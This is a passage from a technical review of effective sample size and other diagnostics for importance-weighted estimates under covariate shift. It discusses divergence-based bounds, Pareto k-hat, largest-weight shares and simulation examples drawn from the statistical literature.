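Maia Polo and Vicente use the bound to justify ESS as a diagnostic, since a larger ESS makes the bound tighter. But the bound is so loose that it can rise without the actual error rising. With 10,000 observations, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.41 when there is no shift, 0.68 when the relative ESS is 0.36, and 1.42 for the ten-dimensional Gaussian shift in the table, where it excludes nothing.

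Cortes and colleagues also give a lower bound on the error of the plain estimate when the weights are bounded. If the class contains a model that is wrong on every input, then with probability at least 2/41², or about 1 in 840, some model's plain estimate is off by at least √(χ²/4n). This bound does not carry over to the self-normalised estimate, for which ESS was designed, because the always-wrong model has a constant loss and a self-normalised estimate of a constant is exact.

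Sanz-Alonso and Wang review a simpler guarantee for the self-normalised estimate. For any function between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is at most 4E_Q[w²]/n. A loss between 0 and 1 spans half that range, so the bound falls to a quarter of this, which is 1 divided by the population ESS. With a population ESS of 360, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.053 for every such loss. The model that errs only on rare cases, the least favourable of the three compared earlier, had a standard error of 0.027. A high population ESS is therefore a sound reason to trust a reweighted estimate of any such loss when the weights are right, but the guarantee does not cover a high ESS computed from one sample.

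### Finite and infinite χ²

All these guarantees need E_Q[w²] to be finite, and Pournaderi (2026) shows what depends on this condition in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*. Conformal prediction gives each prediction a set of values that should contain the truth a chosen share of the time. It does this by scoring held-out predictions, for example by their absolute error, and estimating how the scores are distributed. Under covariate shift, the estimated share of target cases with a score of at most t is the total weight of the source observations with scores of at most t, divided by the total weight of all source observations. At each t, this is a self-normalised estimate of an average of zeros and ones, like an error rate.

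Pournaderi proves that √n times the error of this estimated distribution converges jointly over all t to a Gaussian limit if and only if χ²(P‖Q) is finite. The size of the largest possible weight is irrelevant. If χ²(P‖Q) is infinite, the 1/√n rate fails at every t where the true share lies strictly between 0 and 1.

The estimate still converges to the truth when χ² is infinite, but more slowly. Suppose the probability of a weight above t falls off like t^(−p), with p between 1 and 2. The largest of n weights is then of order n^(1/p), while the weights add up to about n, so the heaviest observation holds a share of order n^(−(1 − 1/p)). The error shrinks at the same rate, up to slowly varying factors. The rescaled error converges to a stable law, which is heavy-tailed and usually lopsided, so a Gaussian error bar computed from the sample is not valid. The limit theorem also assumes that the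 score is unrelated to the weight among the very heaviest observations. In a simulation with p = 1.5, Pournaderi found that the spread of the error shrank like n^(−0.36) as n grew from 250 to 16,000. The theoretical rate is n^(−0.33).

An estimate can therefore be usable even when the population relative ESS is 0. For the Gaussian target with a standard deviation of 1.5, p is 1.8 and the error shrinks like n^(−0.44). A hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of nearly 8, compared with 10 at the usual rate. With p = 1.5, the factor is only 4.6.

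A finite χ² determines the rate at which the error shrinks, but not the size of the error. Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same population relative ESS of 0.44, measuring the coverage error, which is the gap between the intended and actual share of cases covered. At the 90% level, n times the variance of this error is 0.246 if the large weights fall on large scores, 0.114 if they fall on small scores, and 0.206 if weights and scores are unrelated. Only the last value agrees with the usual ESS formula, as the formula's derivation would suggest.

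### How much data is enough

Sanz-Alonso and Wang's bound shows that a sample much larger than E_Q[w²] is enough to estimate any bounded loss accurately. They also prove a partial converse. Suppose the loss is 1 on inputs whose weight is below half of E_Q[w²] and 0 on the rest. Weights average 1 under the source, so the rest make up at most 2/E_Q[w²] of the source, and a much smaller sample will probably contain none of them. The estimate is then exactly 1, and its error is the share of the target that those inputs make up. For example, if rare cases are 1 in 1,000 of the source and half of the target, E_Q[w²] is about 250. A sample of 100 contains no rare cases about nine times in ten, and the estimate is then off by 0.5.

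The argument is convincing only if those heavily weighted inputs make up a substantial part of the target. To ensure this, Sanz-Alonso and Wang assume that the standard deviation of the weights under the target is less than their mean. For a Gaussian shift in the mean, the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean is exp(dλ²) − 1, which exceeds 1 once dλ² is above about 0.69. With λ = 0.5, the assumption fails in three or more dimensions, which covers most of the table. Sanz-Alonso and Wang acknowledge that it may fail in high dimensions and rely on simulations there.

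Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, measure the gap between the distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log w under the target. Their Theorem 1.1 shows that a sample of about exp(KL) is necessary and sufficient for the plain estimate, provided that log w varies little around its average under the target. KL is never larger than D₂, so this sample size is never larger than exp(D₂) = E_Q[w²], and it can be much smaller.

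The proof of sufficiency depends on separating off the largest weights. Let n = exp(KL + t) and set aside the inputs with log w above KL + t/2. On the remaining inputs no weight exceeds exp(KL + t/2), so the variance is at most exp(−t/2) times the average squared loss, and the standard deviation at most exp(−t/4) times its root. The inputs set aside may have enormous weights, but if log w varies little they make up very little of the target, so missing them altogether does little harm. The average absolute error is then at most

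√(E_P[L²]) × ( exp(−t/4) + 2√(Pr_P(log w > KL + t/2)) )

To show necessity, let n = exp(KL − t). Inputs with log w above KL − t/2 make up nearly all of the target but are so rare in the source that the sample probably contains none. The average weight is then near 0 instead of 1, so the unnormalised estimate fails even for a constant loss. The self-normalised estimate is correct for constant losses, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar theorem for it using a different loss.

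Their example translates easily to covariate shift. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each feature is yes 50% of the time in the source and 70% in the target. Then exp(KL) is about 3,700 and exp(D₂) is about 2.8 million. The theorem determines the required sample size only up to a factor that depends on how much log w varies, and the standard deviation of log w here is 3.9. Adding one standard deviation to KL before exponentiating gives about 180,000, still far less than 2.8 million.

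The two answers differ because E_Q[w²] determines the root-mean-square error, while KL concerns the error in a typical sample. The root-mean-square error squares each sample's error before averaging, so a few samples with very large errors can dominate it. In the 40-dimensional Gaussian example, the average weight has a root-mean-square error of about 1.5 at n = 10,000, but in a typical sample it is about 0.8 instead of 1, an error of 0.2. Most of the mean squared error comes from draws more than 6.3 standard deviations out, and only about one sample in 800,000 contains such a draw.

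A low population ESS can therefore overstate how much data an analyst needs. In this example it is 0.45, which suggests that 10,000 observations are worth less than one target observation. But if the model errs equally often everywhere, the labels are unrelated to the inputs and the usual formula is exact for the weights actually drawn. An estimate from a typical sample is then as precise as an average of about 30 target observations. If the model's error rate changes along the direction of the shift, the estimate will be worse, because the sample contains only about eight draws beyond the target's centre.

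exp(KL) is only a rough figure for planning sample size. For the 40-dimensional Gaussian it is 148, but log w has a standard deviation of 3.2 under the target, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from 6 to 3,500. The standard deviation falls to a fifth of the KL divergence only when dλ² reaches 100, where exp(KL) is 5 × 10²¹. For this family of shifts, the theorem is therefore most precise at distances where no one could collect enough data. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make the error bounds tight enough for practical use.

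Sanz-Alonso suggests replacing the usual ESS with a KL version when E_Q[w²] is infinite. With weights scaled to add up to 1, it is

KL-based ESS = exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

In the 90/10 example, the KL version gives 600 instead of 360. For a model that errs equally often in both groups, 360 is the correct number of target observations. The KL version is better treated as a guide to when reweighting breaks down than as a count of observations.

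Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a version of their result for estimating a small probability, such as the error rate of a model that seldom fails, to within a small relative error. The required sample size depends on the KL divergence between the source and the target distribution conditioned on failure. If the model is wrong on 40% of rare cases and never on common ones, errors are 4% of the source and exp(KL) is 25, the number of source observations in which one would expect a single error. If it is wrong on 40% of common cases and never on rare ones, exp(KL) is 2.8. The usual ESS is the same for both models.

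### The divergence is rarely known

All of these results assume the distributions are known, but an analyst seldom knows them. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theorem may not be very useful in practice, because computing the KL divergence requires detailed knowledge of the target, and people use importance sampling when they lack that knowledge. They propose a diagnostic based on the largest weight's share of the total weight, and test it on problems with known answers. For the hospital, the target is a set of unlabelled patient records, and the divergence depends most on the kinds of patients that the source rarely contains.

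Estimating the divergence from draws can fail even when both distributions are known. Sanz-Alonso tabulates the sample sizes that reweighting needs when the source is a standard normal and the target is the same normal shifted by m, estimating χ² from 100 million simulated draws. The table lists about 1,000 for m = 3 and 10,000 for m = 3.5, but the exact value, χ² = exp(m²) − 1, gives about 6,700 and 173,000 in the same formula. The table's values are probably too low because half of E_Q[w²] comes from beyond 2m, and if the draws came from the source, even 100 million would probably include none that far out. The KL column, which has a closed form, is accurate.

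ESS is also harder to interpret when the weights are learned. Enabe and Provasi prove that the relative ESS of a learned ratio r, scaled to average 1 under the source, tends to 1/E_Q[r²], and they use this to justify penalising large values of E_Q[r²] while fitting. The limit describes the gap between the source and the target implied by r, which may differ from the real gap. A heavily penalised ratio can have a high ESS because it is flatter than the true weights.

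## Simulations in which the right answer is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses both distributions, so the divergence between them is known. The researcher can then find the true error of a reweighted estimate, either from a formula or by repeating the sampling many thousands of times, and compare it with the ESS.

### Shifted and widened Gaussians

Elvira and colleagues estimated the mean of a standard normal target with the self-normalised estimate, using n = 4, 16 or 256 source draws. In one experiment they kept the source's standard deviation at 1 and moved its mean from 0 to 3. ESS was higher than the loss-specific ESS throughout, and the ratio between them grew as the source mean moved away from the target mean.

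The large-sample variance from the derivation explains the pattern. For a source with mean m, relative ESS tends to exp(−m²), but the loss-specific ESS divided by n tends to exp(−m²)/(1 + m²), so ESS is too high by a factor of 1 + m². The function being averaged is x, whose squared distance from the target mean is greatest in the tails. The weights are largest in the tail farther from the source, so the covariance that Kong dropped is positive.

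In another experiment they centred the source on the target and varied its standard deviation s from 0.6 to 3.6. The same formulas give these large-sample values:

| Source | Relative ESS | Loss-specific ESS / n |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.018 | 0.0037 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
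| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.29 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 0.46 | 0.87 |

The two sources with relative ESS of 0.83 differ by a factor of more than three in how well they estimate the mean. For s between 1 and about 2.5, the weighted sample is more precise than a target sample of the same size, because a wide source draws more points from the tails, where x varies most. For s below about 0.71, the estimate has infinite variance, which ESS does not detect.

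The wide source is only a mild counterexample to the belief that a low ESS always means failure. The loss-specific ESS is 2 − 1/s² times the value from the usual formula, and that factor is always below 2. If the source is wide enough to bring the usual relative ESS down to 0.01, the loss-specific value is therefore still below 0.02, and the estimate is poor by either measure. A low ESS is a seriously false alarm only when the source strongly favours the inputs on which the loss varies, as in Owen's simulation of the software project.

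Martino and colleagues ran simulations with similar Gaussians and also averaged the loss-specific ESS over the ten functions x, x², …, x¹⁰. This average was generally lower than the ESS for x alone. High powers depend on the far tails, so weights that estimate one average well enough may be nearly useless for estimating a loss dominated by a few extreme errors.

ESS also doesn't account for how the data were collected, so it can understate precision. Elvira and colleagues built a target from three equally common normal clusters with means −3, 0 and 3 and standard deviation 1, and a source identical to it. All the weights are 1, so ESS equals n. But when they drew exactly a third of the sample from each cluster, the true effective sample size was about 7n, because fixing the proportions removes the variance between clusters, which is 6 of the target's total variance of 7. An estimate from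 source data with fixed quotas for each hospital or age group may likewise be more precise than the ESS implies.

Another of their examples concerns rare events. Source and target are both standard normal, and the quantity to estimate is the probability that x is more than α from zero. With 256 draws, the standard error is 29% of the true probability for α = 2, 120% for α = 3 and nearly 800% for α = 4, and this percentage grows without limit as α increases. ESS is correctly 256 every time, since all the draws come from the target. But 256 draws provide very little information about an event that happens once in 16,000 cases, as it does for α = 4. A high ESS therefore doesn't show that the estimated error rate of a model that seldom fails is reliable.

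### A sample that misses half of the target

In each of those examples the sample contained at least some of the inputs that mattered. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case in which it usually doesn't. The source is uniform over 10,000 points. The target puts just over half of its probability on the last point and spreads the rest evenly over the others, so the last point has weight 5,000.5 and every other point has weight 0.5.

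The last point has probability 0.0001 under the source distribution and 0.5 under the target, so a sample of 100 source draws misses it 99% of the time. The sampled points then all have the same weight, about 0.5, and ESS is 100. The population relative ESS is about 1/2,500, so 100 draws are worth about 0.04 target observations. If a model is wrong only on the last point, its target risk is 0.5, but the estimate from such a sample is 0.

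The other 1% of samples almost always contain the point once. It then holds 99% of the total weight, ESS is 1.02 and the estimated risk is 0.99. Adding the only observation that is informative about half of the target therefore lowers ESS from 100 to about 1. With 100,000 draws the point turns up about ten times, ESS is about 40, and the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.08, the same as 40 target observations would give. So the formula is accurate in this example once the sample contains the point enough times, and its failure comes entirely from samples that lack the point.

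The same thing happens in current practice with neural samplers, which are networks trained to draw from a distribution whose formula is known only up to a constant factor. Here the sampler is the source, and its users check it with ESS. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) built a target of eight well-separated clusters in 16 dimensions and a sampler that exactly reproduces only one of them, which holds 13% of the target. In three runs, the relative ESS was between 0.979 and 0.996, although the sampler missed the other 87%. Trained samplers that had settled on two of the eight clusters had relative ESS between 0.907 and 0.965 while missing 78% to 87% of the target.

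Xu also proves that this holds beyond the example. Suppose that, on the region the sampler covers, its density is within a factor of exp(δ), above or below, of the target density renormalized to that region. The largest and smallest weights then differ by a factor of at most exp(2δ), so the population relative ESS is at least exp(−4δ). With δ = 0.1, it is at least 0.67, however much of the target lies outside the region.

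Chatterjee and Diaconis's source eventually produces the heavy point, whereas Xu's sampler gives practically no probability to the missing clusters, so the support condition fails and no feasible amount of data would help. An analyst with only one dataset cannot tell which case applies. If the sampler reaches every cluster but in the wrong proportions, the weights differ between clusters and ESS falls, as in the 90/10 example. ESS gives no information about inputs that are missing from the sample.

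The average weight can reveal that part of the target is missing, which effective sample size cannot. Xu shows that when the scale of the weights is known, their average tends to the share of the target that the source covers. Every sample that misses Chatterjee and Diaconis's heavy point has an average weight of 0.5 instead of 1. But if the source covers the whole target, the average tends to 1 however wrong the proportions are. The average is also useless when the weights are known only up to a constant.

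### A standard error that stays small

Many users check a reweighted estimate by computing its standard error from the same weighted sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis tested this check on inputs that are counts, distributed as Binomial(100, 0.5) in the source and Binomial(100, 0.7) in the target. The weights are the same as for the 100 yes-or-no features discussed earlier, where exp(KL) is about 3,700 and E_Q[w²] about 2.8 million. They used a loss that is always 1, so the plain estimate is the average weight and the right answer is 1. As n rose from 1 to a million, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, although the estimate had not converged, judging by its actual error.

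For example, in a sample of 1,000 where the largest count is 65 and the others occur about as often as expected, the average weight is 0.18, with an estimated standard error of 0.07. The true mean is 1, so the estimate is off by 0.82, about twelve estimated standard errors. The true standard deviation of the average weight over repeated samples is 53. Nearly all of that comes from samples containing counts in the 80s, though fewer than one source draw in a billion reaches 80.

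Their Theorem 2.1 shows that the fault is general. Suppose someone keeps adding data until the estimated variance of the plain estimate drops below a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − 4ε, this rule is satisfied at or before a sample size that depends only on ε. This holds for any source and target, and for any loss whose mean square on the target is at most 1, which includes every loss between 0 and 1. Since some problems need arbitrarily many observations, the rule must stop too early on some of them. The limit on the sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem establishes the fault in principle but gives no guidance on real sample sizes.

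A rough argument shows why such a limit exists. At sample size n, weights much smaller than n average out and add little to the estimated variance. Weights much larger than n are so rare in the source that the sample probably has none. Only weights of about the same size as n can make the estimated variance large. The target's total probability is 1, so it cannot put a substantial share on weights of every size, and n eventually reaches a size that has very little of that probability.

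The theorem does not cover ESS. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that the more commonly used self-normalised versions of the variance estimate may have the same defect, though they have no proof of this. They are suspicious of any diagnostic that depends on the accuracy of an importance sampling estimate. ESS is such a diagnostic, because its denominator estimates E_Q[w²] from the sample.

On their own binomial example, however, ESS does well as a warning. For a loss that is always 1, the variance estimate and ESS are linked exactly:

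estimated variance = (average weight)² × (1/ESS − 1/n)

When the sample lacks the heavily weighted inputs, the average weight is far too low. The estimated variance looks small because it contains the square of this average as a factor, which ESS does not. ESS is about 7 in the sample of 1,000 above, and few people would trust an estimate with an ESS that low. For some losses, ESS is even a better warning than the loss-specific standard error. For example, a model that errs whenever the count is 70 or more has a target risk of 0.55, but its estimated risk and standard error in this sample are both 0.

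The binomial weights rise gradually, by a factor of 2.3 for each extra yes. A sample that misses the most important inputs therefore still includes a few moderately heavy ones, which lower ESS. In the 10,000-point example, no weight lies between 0.5 and 5,000.5. Whether ESS is low when it should be seems to depend largely on whether the weights have such a middle range. Smooth shifts in many features tend to produce one, but a distinct group of patients whom the source hospital almost never sees may not.

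### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis proposed their own diagnostic. Let Q_n be the largest weight in a sample of size n divided by the sum of that sample's weights, and let q_n be the expected value of Q_n over all samples of that size. They suggest accepting n as large enough when q_n falls below a threshold such as 0.01.

Q_n is the largest weight after the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The sum of the squared scaled weights is at least Q_n² and at most Q_n. ESS is the reciprocal of that sum, so it lies between 1/Q_n and 1/Q_n². For example, if Q_n is 0.01, ESS is at least 100.

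On the binomial example, with q_n estimated from 500 simulated samples at each n, q_n was stable and correctly showed that small samples had not converged. In Knuth's problem of random paths across a 10 × 10 grid, q_n was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws, started to become small around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that q_n must be small whenever the plain estimate of a constant is accurate, although the bound is too weak to use in practice. Users need the converse, that the estimate is accurate whenever q_n is small, for which Chatterjee and Diaconis give a heuristic argument and a proof for one family of distributions.

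They offered the missed-point example as a case where the converse fails, but whether it does depends on the number of points. With 10,000 points, q_n is roughly 1/n + n/10,000 for samples much smaller than 10,000. Its lowest value in that range, about 0.02 at n = 100, is just above the suggested threshold, so these samples would correctly fail the rule. With a million points and a sample of 1,000, q_n is 0.002 and the sample passes, even though 99.9% of such samples miss half of the target.

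Where q_n does better than ESS here, it does so because it averages over many samples, including the 1% that contain the heavy point. The average of 1/ESS over the same samples is also about 0.02. Someone with a single dataset has only Q_n, which is 0.01 in every sample of 100 points that misses the heavy one. Resampling from that dataset does not help, because it can only return points already in it.

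### Pareto k-hat

Pareto k-hat is the rival to ESS with the most practical use behind it. Vehtari and colleagues, in the 2024 version of their paper, fit a curve to the largest weights and ask how fast the tail falls off. With n weights, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Sort the weights and take the M largest, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down. For n = 1,000 this is 94.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. It has a scale and a shape k, and for positive k the probability of a weight above t eventually falls like t^(−1/k).
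3. Replace the M largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, never going above the largest original weight.
4. Warn the user if the estimated shape, k-hat, exceeds 1 − 1/log₁₀(n) or 0.7, whichever is smaller.

The third step, Pareto smoothing, makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. The shape k is the reciprocal of the exponent p in Pournaderi's results. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, connected k to the Rényi divergences. When k is above 0.5, the χ² divergence is infinite and the population relative ESS is 0. They treated k below 0.5 as good, from 0.5 to 0.7 as usable and above 0.7 as unreliable.

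The cut-off of 0.7 for k comes from both theory and simulation. Vehtari and colleagues found that keeping the error of the smoothed estimate to roughly 10% takes about 10^(1/(1−k)) observations, which is 100 for k = 0.5, about 2,200 for k = 0.7 and 100,000 for k = 0.8. Solving this formula for k gives a threshold that rises with sample size, from 0.5 for 100 observations to 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 a little above 2,000. A larger k could be acceptable in larger samples, but they keep 0.7 as the ceiling because above it bias makes up most of the error and the estimated standard error becomes too small.

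The main test uses an exponential target with rate 1 and an exponential source with a higher rate θ, so the source rarely produces large values. The weights exactly follow a Pareto distribution with k = 1 − 1/θ, and the formula for the required sample size reduces to 10^θ.

| Source rate θ | k | Population relative ESS | Observations needed, 10^θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 32 |
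| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 billion |

The population relative ESS is the same in the last four rows, though one of those problems is easy and another is hopeless. The ESS of a single sample does not separate them cleanly either. With θ = 3, a typical sample of 10,000 has an ESS of roughly 800, and a sample 100 times larger has an ESS only about 20 times larger. One can infer this slow growth from k but not from the ESS of 800. Over 1,000 repetitions at each setting, with sample sizes from 100 to 100,000, smoothing always gave a smaller error than the raw weights. The estimated standard errors of the smoothed estimates were about right for k up to 0.7 and too small above that.

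K-hat can also reveal problems that the theoretical k does not. In another test, the target was a normal distribution in D dimensions and the source was a Student-t distribution with slightly heavier tails. The weights have an upper limit for every D, so their variance is always finite and the true k is negative. But in 1,024 dimensions that limit is about 2 × 10⁷⁷, and the weights in a sample of 10,000 draws are far below it. By 128 dimensions, only a few draws had weights noticeably above zero. K-hat rose past 0.7 as the dimension grew and ESS collapsed, because k-hat describes the weights in the sample, not those that might appear in an impossibly large one.

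Vehtari and colleagues also tested k-hat on real data, using models of 105 proteins in 283 breast cancer tumours. They wanted to know how well a model predicts each observation when fitted without it. They approximated this by reweighting draws from a single fit to all the data, and got the correct value by refitting without the observation. The estimated standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 but not when it was above. Models that assumed normally distributed errors had 352 cases above the threshold, and models more tolerant of outliers had 53.

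Later work supports distrusting estimates whose k-hat exceeds the threshold, although such estimates can still be accurate. Vehtari and Bockting (2026), in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, ran 100 repetitions on each of 37 combinations of model and dataset and concluded that smoothed estimates can be trusted only when every k-hat is below 0.7. They also report earlier cases in which estimates stayed close to their reference although k-hat was above 0.7. A high k-hat means that the weights look heavy-tailed, but it does not measure how large the error is if the tail stops somewhere beyond the data. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) likewise cautions that a large k-hat does not necessarily make an approximation useless.

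Vehtari and Bockting describe a repair called moment matching, which shifts and stretches the draws to make the weights more even. An earlier study found that it lowered k-hat but did not always improve the estimate, possibly because it reuses the same draws. Vehtari and Bockting now combine an error estimate with separate reliability checks, since an error estimate from the same draws as the original estimate can fail for the same reasons.

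K-hat fails on the missed-point example because a hundred equal weights have no tail to fit. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge the failure but call the example artificial, and say that, except with very small samples, they have not seen such behaviour in any of their simulations or applications. This is reassuring for the problems they work on, where the weights usually vary smoothly, but less so for a shift between a few distinct groups. In the 90/10 example, the 94 largest of 1,000 weights all equal 5, so k-hat has no tail to fit even when the sample is good.

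### Counts based on entropy

The KL-based ESS that Sanz-Alonso suggested is a count based on entropy, which measures how evenly a total is divided. Computer scientists call it the perplexity of the weights. Aufort, Pudlo and Burgarella (2022) use it in *Tempered, Anti-trunctated, Multiple Importance Sampling* to track the progress of an algorithm that improves its source step by step. Divided by n, it tends to exp(−KL), so we can use it to estimate the KL divergence.

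The estimated divergence cannot exceed log n, and Aufort and colleagues point out that it is therefore biased when the true divergence is large or the sample small. In the binomial sample of 1,000, the entropy-based count is about 16, which implies a divergence of 4.1. The true value is 8.2, and the highest possible estimate is 6.9. In a sample that misses the heavy point, the estimated divergence is 0. Knowing the true divergence of 3.9 would not have helped much in that case, because exp(3.9) is about 50, which would suggest that 100 draws are plenty. The theorem behind exp(KL) does not apply because log w, which is either −0.7 or 8.5, varies too much.

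The entropy-based count is never smaller than ESS, so it is slower to fall below a warning threshold. For the Gaussian source with mean 1, the loss-specific ESS is 0.18 of n, the ordinary ESS is 0.37 of n and the entropy-based count is 0.61 of n.

Martino and colleagues compared several such counts with the true effective sample size for estimating the mean. When they shifted the source mean, the true value always lay between ESS and 1/Q_n, the reciprocal of the largest share. A count based on the Gini coefficient was closest for small shifts, and 1/Q_n was closest for shifts of 1 and 1.5. But 1/Q_n cannot stay accurate as n grows, because for a Gaussian shift it falls towards 0 as a fraction of n, while the true value approaches a constant fraction. When they fixed the source mean at 1 and varied the source's spread, using only five draws, none of the counts followed the true curve well.

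Like ESS, these counts are limited because they use only the weights. Elvira and colleagues point out that a particle filter gives all its redrawn guesses equal weights, so ESS returns to n even if they are copies of one value. Duplicate patient records would inflate ESS in the same way. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) suggests counting the effective number of source distributions instead, to catch redundancy among them that ESS misses. This count is meant for algorithms that draw from many sources and can replace the redundant ones.

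### Using these checks on a fixed dataset

The table gives each check's value for a sample of 100 that misses the heavy point and for the binomial sample of 1,000. Both samples are inadequate.

| Check | Sample missing the heavy point | Binomial sample |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | 100 of 100 | 7 of 1,000 |
| Largest share, Q_n | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Entropy-based count | 100 | 16 |
| Pareto k-hat | no tail to fit | well above 1 |
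| Standard error of the average weight | 0 | 0.07 |
| Average weight (should be 1) | 0.5 | 0.18 |

All of these can be computed from one dataset, although the last two need weights with a known scale. But q_n needs fresh samples from the source, which the hospital cannot produce. Xu's remedy searches for missing clusters using the formula for the target density, which patient records do not provide. Xu proves that even with the formula, no finite number of evaluations can rule out a cluster that the search never came near.

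ESS, the largest share, the entropy-based count and k-hat all fail in the first column. Any other function of the relative weights would fail too, because an analyst would see the same hundred equal weights if source and target were identical.

Unlike most people who run simulations, an analyst facing covariate shift has draws from the target. The average weight of the target inputs estimates E_P[w], which equals E_Q[w²], and its reciprocal is the population relative ESS. Among 100 target inputs in the missed-point example, the heavy point would appear about 50 times, and the average weight would be about 2,500. In the 40-dimensional Gaussian example, half of E_Q[w²] comes from inputs that turn up once in 8 billion source draws but once in about 1,300 target draws. The calculation requires a weight for every target input, including the kinds that the source sample lacks. When the weights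 are estimated from data, those are the inputs with the least data to estimate them from.

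## Experiments on prediction models

An analyst can use reweighted source data to estimate a model's risk on the target, to train the model, or to decide how large its prediction sets should be. Uneven weights can make one of these uses fail while barely affecting another.

### Risk estimates and the choice of a model

Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, studied the reweighted risk estimate in a small classification problem. The inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.75 in the source and 1 in the target. Labels are −1 or +1, and the chance of +1 rises with the input x and is the same function of x in both. The model is a straight line through zero, θx, and the loss is (θx − y)². For sample sizes from 2 to 64, they drew 10,000 source samples and computed the plain reweighted risk of one fixed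 line with the exact weights.

The population relative ESS is 0.63, which is a mild shift by the usual standard. The weight is 0.75 at x = 0, 3.6 at x = 2 and 25 at x = 3.

Most samples contained no heavily weighted error and gave an estimate somewhat below the true risk, while a few contained one and gave an estimate far above it. The overestimates and underestimates cancel on average because the plain estimate is unbiased, but in the smallest samples about twice as many estimates fell below the average as above it. The paper's abstract states the opposite directions, but its histograms and conclusion agree with this account. If the source is wider than the target, the directions reverse.

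ESS can reveal large overestimates but not slight underestimates. A large overestimate requires a heavily weighted observation, which also lowers ESS. For example, two observations at x = 0.2 and x = 2 have an ESS of 1.41. Two observations at x = 0.2 and x = 0.5 have an ESS of 2.00, the maximum, and their weights give no sign that the estimate may be slightly too low.

Kouw and Loog then used the estimate to choose a model. They wrote the slope as 0.28 + λ and picked the λ with the lowest reweighted risk. The best slope for the target is 0.56, so the right λ is 0.28. With two observations, the samples with below-average risk estimates gave a λ about 1 too high on average, and the other samples gave one about 2 too low. In this problem the extra target risk equals the square of the error in the slope, so a λ that is 1 too high raises the risk from 0.68 to 1.68. The gap between the two groups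 of samples was smaller with 4 to 8 observations and had nearly disappeared by 32.

As the sample grows, the lopsidedness disappears well before the choice of slope becomes precise. In large samples the variance of the chosen slope is about 10.9/n, whereas n labelled target observations would give 0.36/n. The relative ESS for this decision is therefore 0.36/10.9, or 0.033, about a nineteenth of the 0.63 calculated from the weights alone. The slope depends most on inputs far from zero, where the weights are largest.

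The unweighted slope tends to 0.64, which is wrong for the target but adds only 0.0055 to the risk, and its variance is 0.85/n. By these large-sample formulas, weighting gives a better line only with more than about 1,800 observations, even though few people would worry about a relative ESS of 0.63.

### Correcting the estimate with the weights

One remedy is to use the weights to correct the estimate they produce. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2019), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, start from the fact that the weights average exactly 1 under the source. If the average in a sample is above 1, the sample has too many heavy observations, and the risk estimate is probably too high as well. The correction subtracts a multiple of the excess:

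controlled estimate = (1/n) Σ [wᵢLᵢ − β(wᵢ − 1)], with β = Cov(wL, w)/Var(w)

Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. The best β multiplies the variance of the plain estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight. To first order, the self-normalised estimate makes the same correction with β equal to the target risk R, which is usually not the best value.

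In the earlier sample of 1,000 with 120 rare cases, the plain estimate was 0.289 and the self-normalised estimate was 0.265. The average weight is 1.089 and the best β is 0.4375, so the controlled estimate is 0.289 − 0.4375 × 0.089 = 0.25, which is the true risk. The match is exact only because the errors in each group are in their expected proportions. Over repeated samples of 1,000, the standard error is 0.031 for the plain estimate, 0.026 for the self-normalised estimate and 0.025 for the controlled estimate.

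The analyst has to estimate β from the same sample, which adds a bias of order 1/n. The correction also does not help when the sample lacks the rare cases. The weights are then all equal, so the estimated β is 0 and the controlled estimate equals the plain one.

Kouw and colleagues tested the correction in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on part of the data and measures its loss on the rest. They used cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients in a linear classifier. In their synthetic problem, the target was a two-dimensional normal distribution and the source was a narrower, off-centre version of it. They drew 100,000 datasets, each with 50 source observations, and separately examined the 10% with the largest weight variance.

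Over all the datasets, the classifiers chosen with the plain and controlled estimates had almost the same target risk. In the 10% of datasets with the most variable weights, the classifiers chosen with the plain estimate were much worse, but those chosen with the controlled estimate were not. The pattern was similar on real weather records, where the task was to predict high-ozone days and the source was mostly days near the start of the record, except that the controlled estimate also did better over all the datasets.

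Because the average weight is close to 1, the datasets with the largest weight variance are roughly the ones with the lowest ESS. In this experiment, a low ESS therefore identified the samples where ordinary reweighting led to poor choices. But the controlled estimate led to good choices on the same samples, so the low ESS signaled a problem with the ordinary reweighted estimate, not with the data.

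### Training with weights

Another way to use the weights is to train the model on a reweighted loss. Maia Polo and Vicente first tried this on the two Gaussians described earlier, with a label equal to 100 times the first coordinate plus a little noise. They used the true weights to train decision trees, which split the data on one feature at a time and predict the average label in each final group. Each final group had at least 10 observations. For each combination of shift and number of coordinates, they did this on 50 training sets of a million observations each.

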